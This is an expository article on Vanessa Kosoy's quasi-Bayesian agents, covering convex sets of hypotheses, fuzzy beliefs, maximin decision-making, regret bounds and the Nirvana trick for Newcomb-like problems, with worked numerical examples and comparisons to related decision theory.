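# Vanessa Kosoy's Quasi-Bayesian Agents: Reasoning with Convex Sets of Hypotheses

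## What problem was the quasi-Bayesian agent meant to solve?

The quasi-Bayesian agent is a theoretical design for a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by acting in an unfamiliar world and receiving rewards. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what people want), described it in 2019. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian learner, whose hypotheses each describe the world completely, Kosoy's agent uses hypotheses that describe some feature of the world and leave the rest open, and it picks the behaviour with the best guaranteed result. Kosoy never wrote the design up as one paper. Most of it is in comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and in 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel made it part of a broader theory, infra-Bayesianism.

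### Bayesian learners and their guarantees

In reinforcement learning an agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the exchange goes on indefinitely. An environment, formally, is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given the history of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible history. An environment and a policy together fix the probability of every course of events. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of its rewards in which later rewards count for less,

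$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n,$$

where $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about which environment it is in and a prior that assigns each one a probability. It shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations well, and acts to maximize expected utility under the updated probabilities. Theorists usually judge such an agent by its regret, which is how much less value its policy achieves in the true environment than the best policy would. A good learner has low regret whichever of its hypotheses is true.

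Some collections of hypotheses make this impossible for any agent. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven forever and any other first move leads to Hell; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both. Neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of such traps, and both concentrate on hypotheses that an agent can learn to tell apart without falling into one.

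A learning problem is realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable if none does. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any positive probability (a "grain of truth"), Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions applies. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent following one policy will then eventually predict the true probabilities of what happens under that policy, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under another. The theorem gives no such guarantee if the true environment has probability zero in the prior.

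### When every hypothesis is false

Gelb illustrates the failure with coin flips. A learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and it starts by treating all biases as equally likely. Bayesian updating then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads after $s$ heads in $n$ flips is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, all the hypotheses are false, but the learner's forecast still settles at 1/2, the best forecast available from any of them.

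Now suppose the flips come in blocks of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the first seven flips the learner has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and sixteen heads follow. At the end of every long block, the learner gives a probability close to 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next block. It also takes longer to recover each time. It favours heads for the first 3 flips of the 8-tail block, the first 11 of the 32-tail block, and the first 43 of the 128-tail block. More data doesn't fix this, because it can only move probability among hypotheses that are all wrong.

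Adding the doubling pattern to the list of hypotheses would fix this case but not the general problem, because an agent has to compute with its hypotheses and so needs more computing power than it takes to evaluate any one of them. An environment that contains the agent's own hardware, or other agents as capable as itself, is too complex to appear on the list. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. As a second argument for it, Kosoy said in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of your own next action, because you might hear it and do the opposite. According to Kosoy, a Bayesian agent is wrongly certain that the world has low computational complexity, because all its hypotheses have low complexity.

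One reader of Gelb's essay doubted that complexity is the real obstacle. Suppose that a learner must find out whether a hidden function returns the size of a graph's largest clique (a set of points all joined to each other) or of its largest independent set (a set of points with none joined to each other). Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can find out with one query. If it submits a graph in which every point is joined to every other, the function returns the number of points if it measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. The example is sound, and it shows that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could not evaluate. Someone in the same discussion granted this but replied that such cases are contrived, and that escaping non-realizability would take a class of hypotheses that people can actually write down, that an agent can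 feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems a fair answer, because the clique learner succeeds only when someone has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

The problem was pressing for Kosoy because of the learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment, the research programme she set out in 2018. One of its broad aims is to prove theorems about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it does not initially know. A proof that assumes realizability does not cover an AI working in the physical world, let alone one that modifies itself or deals with others who are modelling it.

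Learning theory already had tools for the non-realizable, or agnostic, case. They usually guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the best of its hypotheses, whatever the environment does. But these guarantees mostly concern short-term forecasts, since a learner that forecasts a thousand steps ahead must wait a thousand steps to find out whether each forecast was right. Kosoy knew of only one agnostic result for long-term forecasting, published by Shalizi in 2009, and none for reinforcement learning. Shalizi's result requires the environment to be ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern, and Kosoy thought this assumption too strong for realistic cases.

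### Incomplete models

Kosoy's approach starts from the observation that a very complex world can still have simple features. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every odd-numbered bit might be 0 while the even-numbered bits follow no rule the learner could compute. No hypothesis the learner can handle describes the whole sequence, but half of the bits are perfectly predictable.

To express this half-knowledge, Kosoy takes every probability distribution over sequences and keeps those that make each odd bit 0 with certainty. The even bits may be fair coin flips, all 1, or the output of an uncomputable process, depending on the distribution. The resulting set is convex because a weighted average of any two members also makes every odd bit 0, and so belongs to the set. A convex set used in this way is called an incomplete model. It combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty,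 to which the agent assigns no probabilities.

On AXRP, Filan asked Kosoy why the learner needs the whole set, when a Bayesian could spread a prior over its members and average them. The average is itself a single distribution, so it commits the learner to definite predictions about the even bits. If the average treats them as fair flips, for example, the learner is certain that about half of them will be 1 in the long run, and it will accept any bet on them at slightly favourable odds. Choosing a different average doesn't avoid the problem, because for every forecasting rule there is a sequence whose odd bits are all 0 and whose even bits are always the ones the rule considers less likely. The incomplete model is true of that sequence, but the average is wrong about its even bits forever. Kosoy's agent does have a prior, but the prior assigns probabilities to whole sets.

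Both the convex sets and the name "quasi-Bayesian" predate Kosoy's work. Girón and Ríos (1980), in *Quasi-Bayesian behaviour*, examined Bayesian decision theory without the assumption that a rational person can compare every pair of acts. Their theory represents a person's beliefs with a convex set of distributions and includes ordinary Bayesianism as a special case. Cozman (1997), in *An Informal Introduction to Quasi-Bayesian Theory*, kept the name and found the original theory elegant but unfinished, because it had no account of how to condition on evidence and no clear criterion for decisions. *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation* (2013) applied the same theory to agents that make plans. Kosoy's term closely matches this older usage, but it is uncertain whether she took it from there. She told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability, the general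 study of such sets, when the idea came to her. She regarded the link to reinforcement learning as the new part.

### From forecasting to action

The first rigorous result came two years before the agent and concerned prediction alone. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considered a forecaster that sees an endless series of observations and, after each one, issues a probability distribution over the entire future. The forecaster has a countable list of incomplete models. Kosoy proved that some forecaster has the following property: for every model $M$ on the list, and every true distribution that belongs to $M$, with probability 1

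$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n,\,M_n\big)=0.$$

$F_n$ is the forecast after $n$ observations, and $M_n$ is, roughly, the set of distributions that $M$ still allows after them. The distance $d_n$ from a forecast to the nearest member of that set is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, which compares the expected values of functions of limited size and steepness under two distributions. In the bit example, the forecaster becomes more and more confident that the coming odd bits will be 0, and the theorem doesn't constrain its forecasts of the even bits. If several incomplete models are true at once, the forecast converges to each of them. Convergence holds even if an adversary chooses the true distribution from within $M$ in response to the forecasts.

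The proof treats the forecast as the set of prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who bet against the forecast wherever it departs from the model. Their bets make a profit on average if the model is true. A fixed-point theorem shows that prices always exist at which the gamblers together make no net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If a model were true and the forecast kept departing from it, the model's gamblers would win without limit, so the forecast must eventually agree with it. Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, a scheme for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

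Incomplete models can capture more than fixed patterns. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires only that each always have a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers every process, however complex, that is observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, announced the result in *New paper* (2018) and stressed that such a forecaster can make predictions about environments as complex as itself or more so. The theorem only partly supports this, because it doesn't account for computational cost. It is also asymptotic, with no bound on how long the convergence takes. Its notion of closeness is weaker than the one in the theorem on merging opinions, because how far ahead the forecasts become reliable depends, informally speaking, on the choice of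 the distances $d_n$.

The larger gap was that a forecaster only observes, while an agent also acts. An agent's choices determine what it sees, so it learns little about policies it never tries. In a forum post that preceded the paper, Kosoy had sketched an agent that maximizes expected utility according to the prices of such a market. But to find the best policy by trial, the agent would have to test candidates over the entire future it cares about, which would again rule out long-term planning. The theorem also allows the forecast to converge to any point in the set, so an agent that relied on it could risk a great deal on an arbitrary guess about the even bits.

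The 2019 design drops the single forecast and judges each policy by its worst case over the set. Kosoy called the corresponding learning problem quasi-realizable, meaning that no hypothesis fully describes the world but some incomplete model is true of it. She used a multi-armed bandit to argue that this problem is easier than the agnostic setting. In a multi-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly picks an option, or "arm", and sees its reward. In her example, the arms are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each has a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

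If the learner knows that the reward is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the arm's number, the problem is realizable and easy. The learner can determine the polynomial by trying $d+1$ different arms, then calculate where it peaks. But if the reward function may have any shape, the problem is hopeless, because the arms already tried give no information about the others and the learner may never try the best one.

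In an intermediate case, the reward is arbitrary, but each incomplete hypothesis states that it never falls below a particular polynomial of degree at most $d$. Several such lower bounds may be correct. The learner no longer has to find the best arm, only to get a reward at least as high as the highest peak among the correct bounds. Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic. In each round, the learner picks the polynomial with the highest peak among those consistent with the rewards seen so far, and tries the arm at that peak. If the reward is at least as high as the peak, the learner has met the goal, because every correct bound is still among the candidates and none has a higher peak. If the reward is lower, the polynomial is not a correct bound, and the learner discards it.

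Suppose the learner considers only straight lines ($d=1$). It begins with the constant line at 1, tries arm 0.5 and gets 0.4. The most optimistic line still possible falls from 0.8 at arm 0 to 0 at arm 1, so it tries arm 0 and gets 0.3. The most optimistic line is now the mirror image, which rises from 0 at arm 0 to 0.8 at arm 1, so it tries arm 1 and gets 0.6. No remaining line goes above 0.6, so the learner can keep choosing arm 1. Arm 0.7 might give 0.9, and the learner would never try it, but no correct straight-line bound implied so high a reward.

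Kosoy thought the algorithm probably converges quickly when $d$ is low, but she derived no rate. An example in one of her later comments gives some reason to keep the restriction to low $d$. The arms and the hypotheses are both points on a sphere of dimension $d$, and under hypothesis $h$ the arm $a$ gives a reward of at least the inner product $h\cdot a$. An adversary can set the rewards so that each trial rules out only the hypotheses very near the arm just tried. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the goal then takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ trials, which for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about ten billion, up to a constant factor. Learning is far easier when the hypotheses are linear equations, because each failure of the optimistic choice removes at least one dimension from the space of candidates, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A full formal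 treatment of bandits whose arms carry convex sets of distributions came only in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025).

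## How does the agent represent its beliefs, choose and learn?

An incomplete model either includes or excludes each environment. Kosoy's agent can also use a graded version, called a fuzzy belief, which gives each environment a degree of membership between 0 and 1. This lets a designer demand more of the agent in some environments than in others.

### Fuzzy beliefs

A weighted average of two environments is a third environment, in which a weighted coin toss at the start selects one of the two. A policy's expected utility in the average is the weighted average of its expected utilities in the two. A fuzzy belief is a concave function $\phi:\mathcal{E}\to[0,1]$ with supremum 1, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the space of all environments and $\phi$ gives each environment's degree of membership. Concavity means that an average of environments has at least the average of their degrees of membership,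 and it corresponds to the convexity of an incomplete model. Supremum 1 means that some environments have full membership or come arbitrarily close to it.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the utility $U$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(\phi)=1+\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu\pi}[U]-\phi(\mu)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mu\pi}[U]$ is the policy's expected utility in environment $\mu$. The agent picks the policy with the highest value. It helps to picture an imaginary opponent, whom infra-Bayesian writers call Murphy, choosing the environment once the policy is fixed. Murphy wants the agent's score to be low but has to add $1-\phi(\mu)$ to it as the price of choosing $\mu$. An environment with full membership costs Murphy nothing, and one with membership 0.5 costs 0.5.

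For an incomplete model $\Phi$, Kosoy takes $\phi$ to be the smallest concave function that equals 1 everywhere on $\Phi$. The value is then just the minimum expected utility over the set. Call that minimum $m$. Murphy can hold the agent to $m$ at no cost by choosing the worst member of $\Phi$. An environment outside $\Phi$ has membership $t$ only if it is an average that puts weight $t$ on some member of $\Phi$ and $1-t$ on something else. The agent's expected utility there is at least $tm$, and Murphy pays $1-t$, so the score is at least $tm+(1-t)$. Since $m\le 1$, this is never below $m$, and Murphy gains nothing by leaving the set:

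$$V_\pi(\phi)=\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu\pi}[U].$$

Suppose the agent has one choice to make. Action A gives a reward between 0.6 and 0.9, action B gives a reward between 0.2 and 1, and the agent knows nothing more. The worst cases are 0.6 and 0.2, so it picks A. Now add an environment with membership 0.5 in which A gives 0 and B gives 1. If the agent picks A, Murphy chooses the new environment, where the score is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent picks B, the score there would be 1.5, so Murphy stays with the original set and B is still worth 0.2. The agent still picks A, though A's value has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. It would switch to B only if the new environment's membership rose above 0.8, because A's value would then be below 0.2.

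A reader of the later infra-Bayesian work asked what fact about the world could make a fuzzy belief correct. Kosoy answered in terms of guarantees. With an ordinary set, the agent is guaranteed a certain expected utility if the true environment is a member, and nothing otherwise. With a fuzzy belief, the guarantee varies with the environment. The value formula implies that a policy with value $V$ earns at least $V-(1-\phi(\mu))$ in every environment $\mu$. In the example, choosing A guarantees 0.5 in the environments with full membership and 0 in the added one.

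### Regret and learning

So far the agent has had only one belief, and there was nothing to learn. To define learning, Kosoy compares a policy with the best one for a given belief. The regret of $\pi$ at $\phi$ is

$$\mathrm{Rg}_\pi(\phi,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi'}(\phi,\gamma)-V_\pi(\phi,\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount parameter in the utility. The policy learns $\phi$ if its regret goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1. In that limit a fixed period of exploration costs the agent next to nothing. The policy may itself depend on $\gamma$, since an agent with a longer future can afford to explore for longer.

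The agent starts with a prior $\zeta$, which assigns probabilities to fuzzy beliefs. The Bayesian regret of a policy is its average regret under the prior, $\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\zeta}[\mathrm{Rg}_\pi(\phi,\gamma)]$. The prior is learnable if some policy brings this average to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

Probability and membership affect the agent's choice differently. For example, the agent might assign probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, the original A-or-B set and the added environment, where the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The value of A is then (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 and the value of B is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so the agent picks B. It picked A when the same environment had a membership of 0.5 within a single belief. The choices differ because Murphy can choose within a hypothesis but can't choose which hypothesis holds.

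The whole prior can nevertheless be folded into one fuzzy belief,

$$\phi_\zeta(\mu)=\sup_\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\zeta}\big[\phi(\sigma(\phi))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways to choose one environment for each hypothesis so that the chosen environments average out to $\mu$. If one puts $\phi_\zeta$ into the value formula, the value of any policy turns out to be its average value over the hypotheses. The best policy for $\phi_\zeta$ therefore has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, and if any policy learns the prior, this one does.

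The agent's central guarantee follows in two steps. Suppose that the prior gives an incomplete model $\Phi$ a probability $p>0$, and that the true environment belongs to $\Phi$. Regret is never negative, so the regret at $\Phi$ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $p$. The agent's expected utility in the true environment is then at least

$$\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu\pi'}[U]-\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{p}.$$

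If the prior is learnable, the second term vanishes as $\gamma$ goes to 1, and the agent gets at least the maximin value of $\Phi$. When several properties in the prior are true, this holds for each of them, so the agent gets at least the highest of their maximin values. This was also the learner's goal in the polynomial bandit.

Learnability is restrictive because it rules out traps like the choice between Heaven and Hell. Roughly, hypotheses are learnable if they have finitely many states and the agent can always force a return to the first state. The strength of the guarantee depends on which true properties the prior includes. The property "anything can happen" is true of every environment, but its maximin value is usually too low to be useful.

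### Why the worst case?

This guarantee is Kosoy's main argument for maximin. An agent that chose policies by their best case would have no comparable guarantee, since a policy that does well in the best case may do badly in the actual environment. In 2019 Kosoy thought that a more philosophical defence might exist, like the theorems that derive expected utility from axioms about preferences, but she had not studied the papers on that approach.

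Economists had had such a theorem for thirty years. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) characterizes people who act as if they maximize the minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of probability measures. They rank all acts consistently, and their preferences are continuous and respect dominance. If they prefer one act to another, they still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act whose result is certain. They are also averse to uncertainty, meaning that when they are indifferent between two acts, they like a random mixture of the two at least as much as either.

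Kosoy introduces credal sets (closed convex sets of distributions) with the Ellsberg paradox, which also illustrates the last axiom. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red from the second urn the same as one on black, but value both less than a bet on the first urn. No single probability for red explains this, because a Bayesian's prices for the two bets on the second urn must add up to $100. If the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40 under maximin. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50.

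Maximin is therefore a coherent way to choose. But a critic of the rule will reject the axiom of uncertainty aversion, and the theorem gives no independent reason to accept it. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* constructs Bayesian agents with peculiar priors that show the same aversion to ambiguity. It concludes that the peculiarity comes from maximin, and that maximin is a bad rule.

The usual complaint is that the rule is too pessimistic. One reader of the infra-Bayesian work pointed out that a worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average. In the worst case, you have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans on that basis. The infra-Bayesian reply was that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Some hypothesis in the prior will put a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke. The agent will learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly, assuming the worst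 only about things it can never learn.

A similar exchange concerned a sequence in which another agent chooses some of the bits and seems to favour 1 slightly. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. But if its prior also includes a hypothesis that 1 is more likely, the agent can place an occasional bet, continue while it wins and stop if it keeps losing. It loses little this way if the bits are unpredictable and gains if they aren't.

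I think the pessimism objection is answered for an agent with a long future and a rich prior, and not for anyone else.

The guarantee holds in the limit of a long future, so it doesn't cover a decision that comes only once and leaves the agent no time to learn. Another critic argued that once a set is wide enough to express serious ignorance, every option looks catastrophic and the agent can only choose the least catastrophic one.

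A less pessimistic rule from economics, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the first version of the example, it picks A whenever the worst case has a weight above 0.2. Kosoy showed that maximin can reproduce this rule's choices if one shrinks the set towards the environment most favourable to the chosen action. She also proposed judging decision rules by whether an agent using them can learn natural classes of hypotheses. Hurwicz mixtures pass this test, but a rule that adds the worst cases for two different reward functions generally fails it. Kosoy thought the only other continuous rules that would pass were those that never value a set less when it grows, which in effect treat nature as a collaborator. If no others pass, learnability would itself be an argument for maximin, but Kosoy left open whether any do.

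She also argued in 2019 that maximin over fuzzy beliefs can express almost any long-run goal an agent might be given. For example, if action C always pays 0.5, while D pays 0.4 in one environment and 1 in another, plain maximin picks C. The minimax-regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best action, picks D, because D falls short by at most 0.1 and C can fall short by 0.5. Maximin over a fuzzy belief also picks D if each environment's membership equals the best payoff available in it, here 0.5 and 1. An action's value is its lowest total, across environments, of payoff plus 1 minus membership. C is therefore worth 0.5, the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0, and D is worth 0.9, the smaller of 0.4 + 0.5 and 1 + 0. Each value equals 1 minus the action's largest regret.

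The standard "do at least as well as policy $\pi_0$" is also a special case, in which each environment's membership equals the reward $\pi_0$ would get there. The Nirvana trick, Kosoy's device for dealing with predictors, lets the standard depend on the agent's own policy.

This flexibility weakens the argument for maximin as much as it helps it. In these constructions, the degrees of membership encode what the designer wants, so maximin's ability to imitate other rules is no reason to prefer it to them. Kosoy conceded that such a general framework provides little guidance on what an agent should be like. She saw it as a language for stating goals, and expected the substance to come from theorems about which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn and how much data and computation it needs.

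### Regret bounds

Kosoy submitted *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* as a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in May 2024. Each arm has a fixed credal set of distributions over outcomes. The learner doesn't know these sets, only a class of hypotheses about how they depend on the arms. In each round the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start.

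One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips is fixed, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights themselves. Standard stochastic bandit methods require each setting of the lights to have a stable average result, which it does not have here. Adversarial methods allow the results to drift, but with infinitely many settings they require the reward to vary regularly from one setting to the next, and drivers' behaviour may change abruptly between settings. The thesis gives an optimistic algorithm whose regret over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. With a suitable gap between the best arm and the others, the regret grows only logarithmically. These results cover hypotheses with a linear structure, and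 Kosoy left reinforcement learning to future work.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, took that step. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$, written $\theta\models M$, if it always draws the observation from a distribution in that set. It may choose a different distribution each time, in response to everything the agent has done. The worst-case reward of an action is $f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$, and the regret of an algorithm $\pi$ is

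$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

Research on adversarial learning more often compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. For some robust decision problems, regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, which is a practical reason to use the maximin value instead.

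The algorithm gets its forecasts from a betting market, as Kosoy's 2017 forecaster did, but with an extra gambler who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose a true model implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is compatible with the model, so the model's gambler never bets against it, and without the extra gambler the agent could overrate the arm forever. The extra gambler profits from the error until the market corrects it.

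How fast an agent can learn depends on a quantity that Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much regret the agent must risk on models that its actions can barely distinguish from its current estimate, where $\varepsilon$ sets how close to the estimate a model must be to count. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ. If the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, for example, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the contribution of estimation error, and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$. The bounds still determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than $T$ raised to some power below 1, provided the agent can keep its estimation errors under control.

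For reinforcement learning, each round is an episode of $H$ steps, the action is the policy for the whole episode, and the observation is everything that happens in it. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions over the next state and reward. Every episode starts afresh, so no mistake can trap the agent for good. In this setting the regret is at most of order

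$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, from research on games against opponents whose moves the learner can't see, was of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, but the comparison flatters it a little. One factor of $H$ in the old bound comes from a looser assumption about the size of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which for 10 states and 4 actions is 40 million episodes.

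The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting. An efficient method exists for games in which the learner sees its opponent's moves, but here the learner doesn't see which distribution nature has picked.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) later introduced a stricter benchmark, which reduces to the best policy in hindsight when the opponent never changes its policy. Its algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes against a fixed opponent, which rises to order $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (November 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues proved a bound of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ against arbitrary opponents under the same benchmark. This bound grows linearly with the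 number of states $S$, while Appel and Kosoy's grows like $S^{3/2}$.

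## How does the agent deal with someone who predicts its choices?

Some environments respond to what an agent is going to do, or to what it would have done in other circumstances. Decision theorists study them through thought experiments about a predictor, often called Omega. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box holds. Yet people who take only the opaque box leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

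Counterfactual mugging adds a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for a small payment. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you a large prize only if it predicted that you would have paid. Once Omega has asked, paying gains you nothing, but anyone who could commit in advance would commit to paying. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because it uses the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

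Neither problem fits the usual definition of an environment, in which the next observation depends only on past actions and observations. The contents of the opaque box depend on an action the agent hasn't taken yet, and the prize depends on an action it would have taken if the coin had landed differently. This causes trouble for standard reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that such learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, so they may miss the best policy. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if the agent has no reason to depart from it when the predictor expects it. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because once the predictor has filled the opaque box, taking both pays $1,000 more.

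### Murphy takes the predictor's place

Kosoy treats Omega's prediction as one more thing to which the agent assigns no probabilities. Where Omega would predict the agent's action in some situation, Murphy instead makes a guess that the agent can't see. The rest of the world responds to this guess as it would to Omega's prediction. If the agent later reaches that situation, its action shows whether the guess was right. If the guess was wrong, the agent enters Nirvana, an imaginary state of infinite or very high reward. Otherwise, everything proceeds as usual.

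Murphy therefore avoids wrong guesses that the agent could expose. The worst case for each policy is then the one in which Murphy guessed it correctly, and the agent chooses as if its policy controlled the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the outcomes are:

| Agent's choice | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
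| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Maximin takes one box. Without Nirvana it would take both, because the worst cases would be nothing for one box and $1,000 for both.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, described the incomplete model as a set of environments, one for each policy that Murphy might guess. Each is an ordinary environment that has the guess written into it and responds only to actions. The outcome depends on the policy because Murphy looks at the policy before he picks the environment.

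Kosoy worked through a version of counterfactual mugging that repeats forever. Each round begins with Murphy's hidden guess about whether the agent will pay if asked, and then a fair coin decides what happens. On one side of the coin, the agent gets a prize of 1 if Murphy guessed that it would pay and nothing otherwise, and the guess goes untested. On the other side, the agent faces a request for 0.1. If its answer proves Murphy wrong, it gets a bonus of 2, which stands in for Nirvana. The average rewards per round are:

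| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses payment | Murphy guesses refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 | (0 + 2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore pays, and it would do so with any bonus above 0.1. If the bonus is above 1, Murphy does best to guess correctly against a paying agent. The same model works if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent can't compute, such as a distant digit of π, because the agent can't distinguish such digits from random ones.

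*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) explains the trick for Newcomb's problem. One reader suspected that the trick was just evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world and so also takes one box. The author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem, but pointed out that they differ in counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent that has already seen the coin land badly compares losing money with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

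### Kosoy's account of counterfactuals

Alignment researchers had tried to derive what would happen if the agent acted differently from an objective description of the universe, such as a computer program. The agent would have to find every copy of itself in the program, and anything else whose behaviour is logically tied to its own, and imagine controlling all of it. According to Kosoy, nobody had defined this rigorously in a way that handles all the standard problems.

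Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to look for counterfactuals that hold independently of any observer. Her agent learns a description of the universe from its own point of view, not an objective one, and this description already includes what would follow from each policy. Other observers may describe the same counterfactual differently. Suppose the agent takes one box after Omega predicted that it would take both. In the agent's description this leads to Nirvana, while in Omega's it leads to an empty box and the agent learns that its beliefs were wrong. For a third party who is certain that Omega never errs, the question of what would happen has no answer, because the event has probability zero.

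In another comment, Kosoy used the same device to transfer a user's counterfactuals to an AI. The user sees choosing the AI's policy as an action and has beliefs about what would follow from each choice. In the AI's model, Murphy guesses the policy, the world behaves as the user would expect under that policy, and departing from the guessed policy leads to Nirvana. If the user thinks of the policy as a commitment made at a certain moment, the AI will reason from that moment too.

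### Does this formalize the right problem?

A reader of Kosoy's original comment objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies the reward for a wrong prediction. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes and the agent takes only one, the agent gets nothing. Replacing that zero reward with an infinite one seemed to the reader to change the problem. Kosoy answered that the agent should be judged by its behaviour, and that in a repeated Newcomb's problem it will learn to get the highest reward available, however strange its internal picture of the world. The reader came to accept this and suggested another way to think of it, which leaves the payoffs alone but adds a person who will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong.

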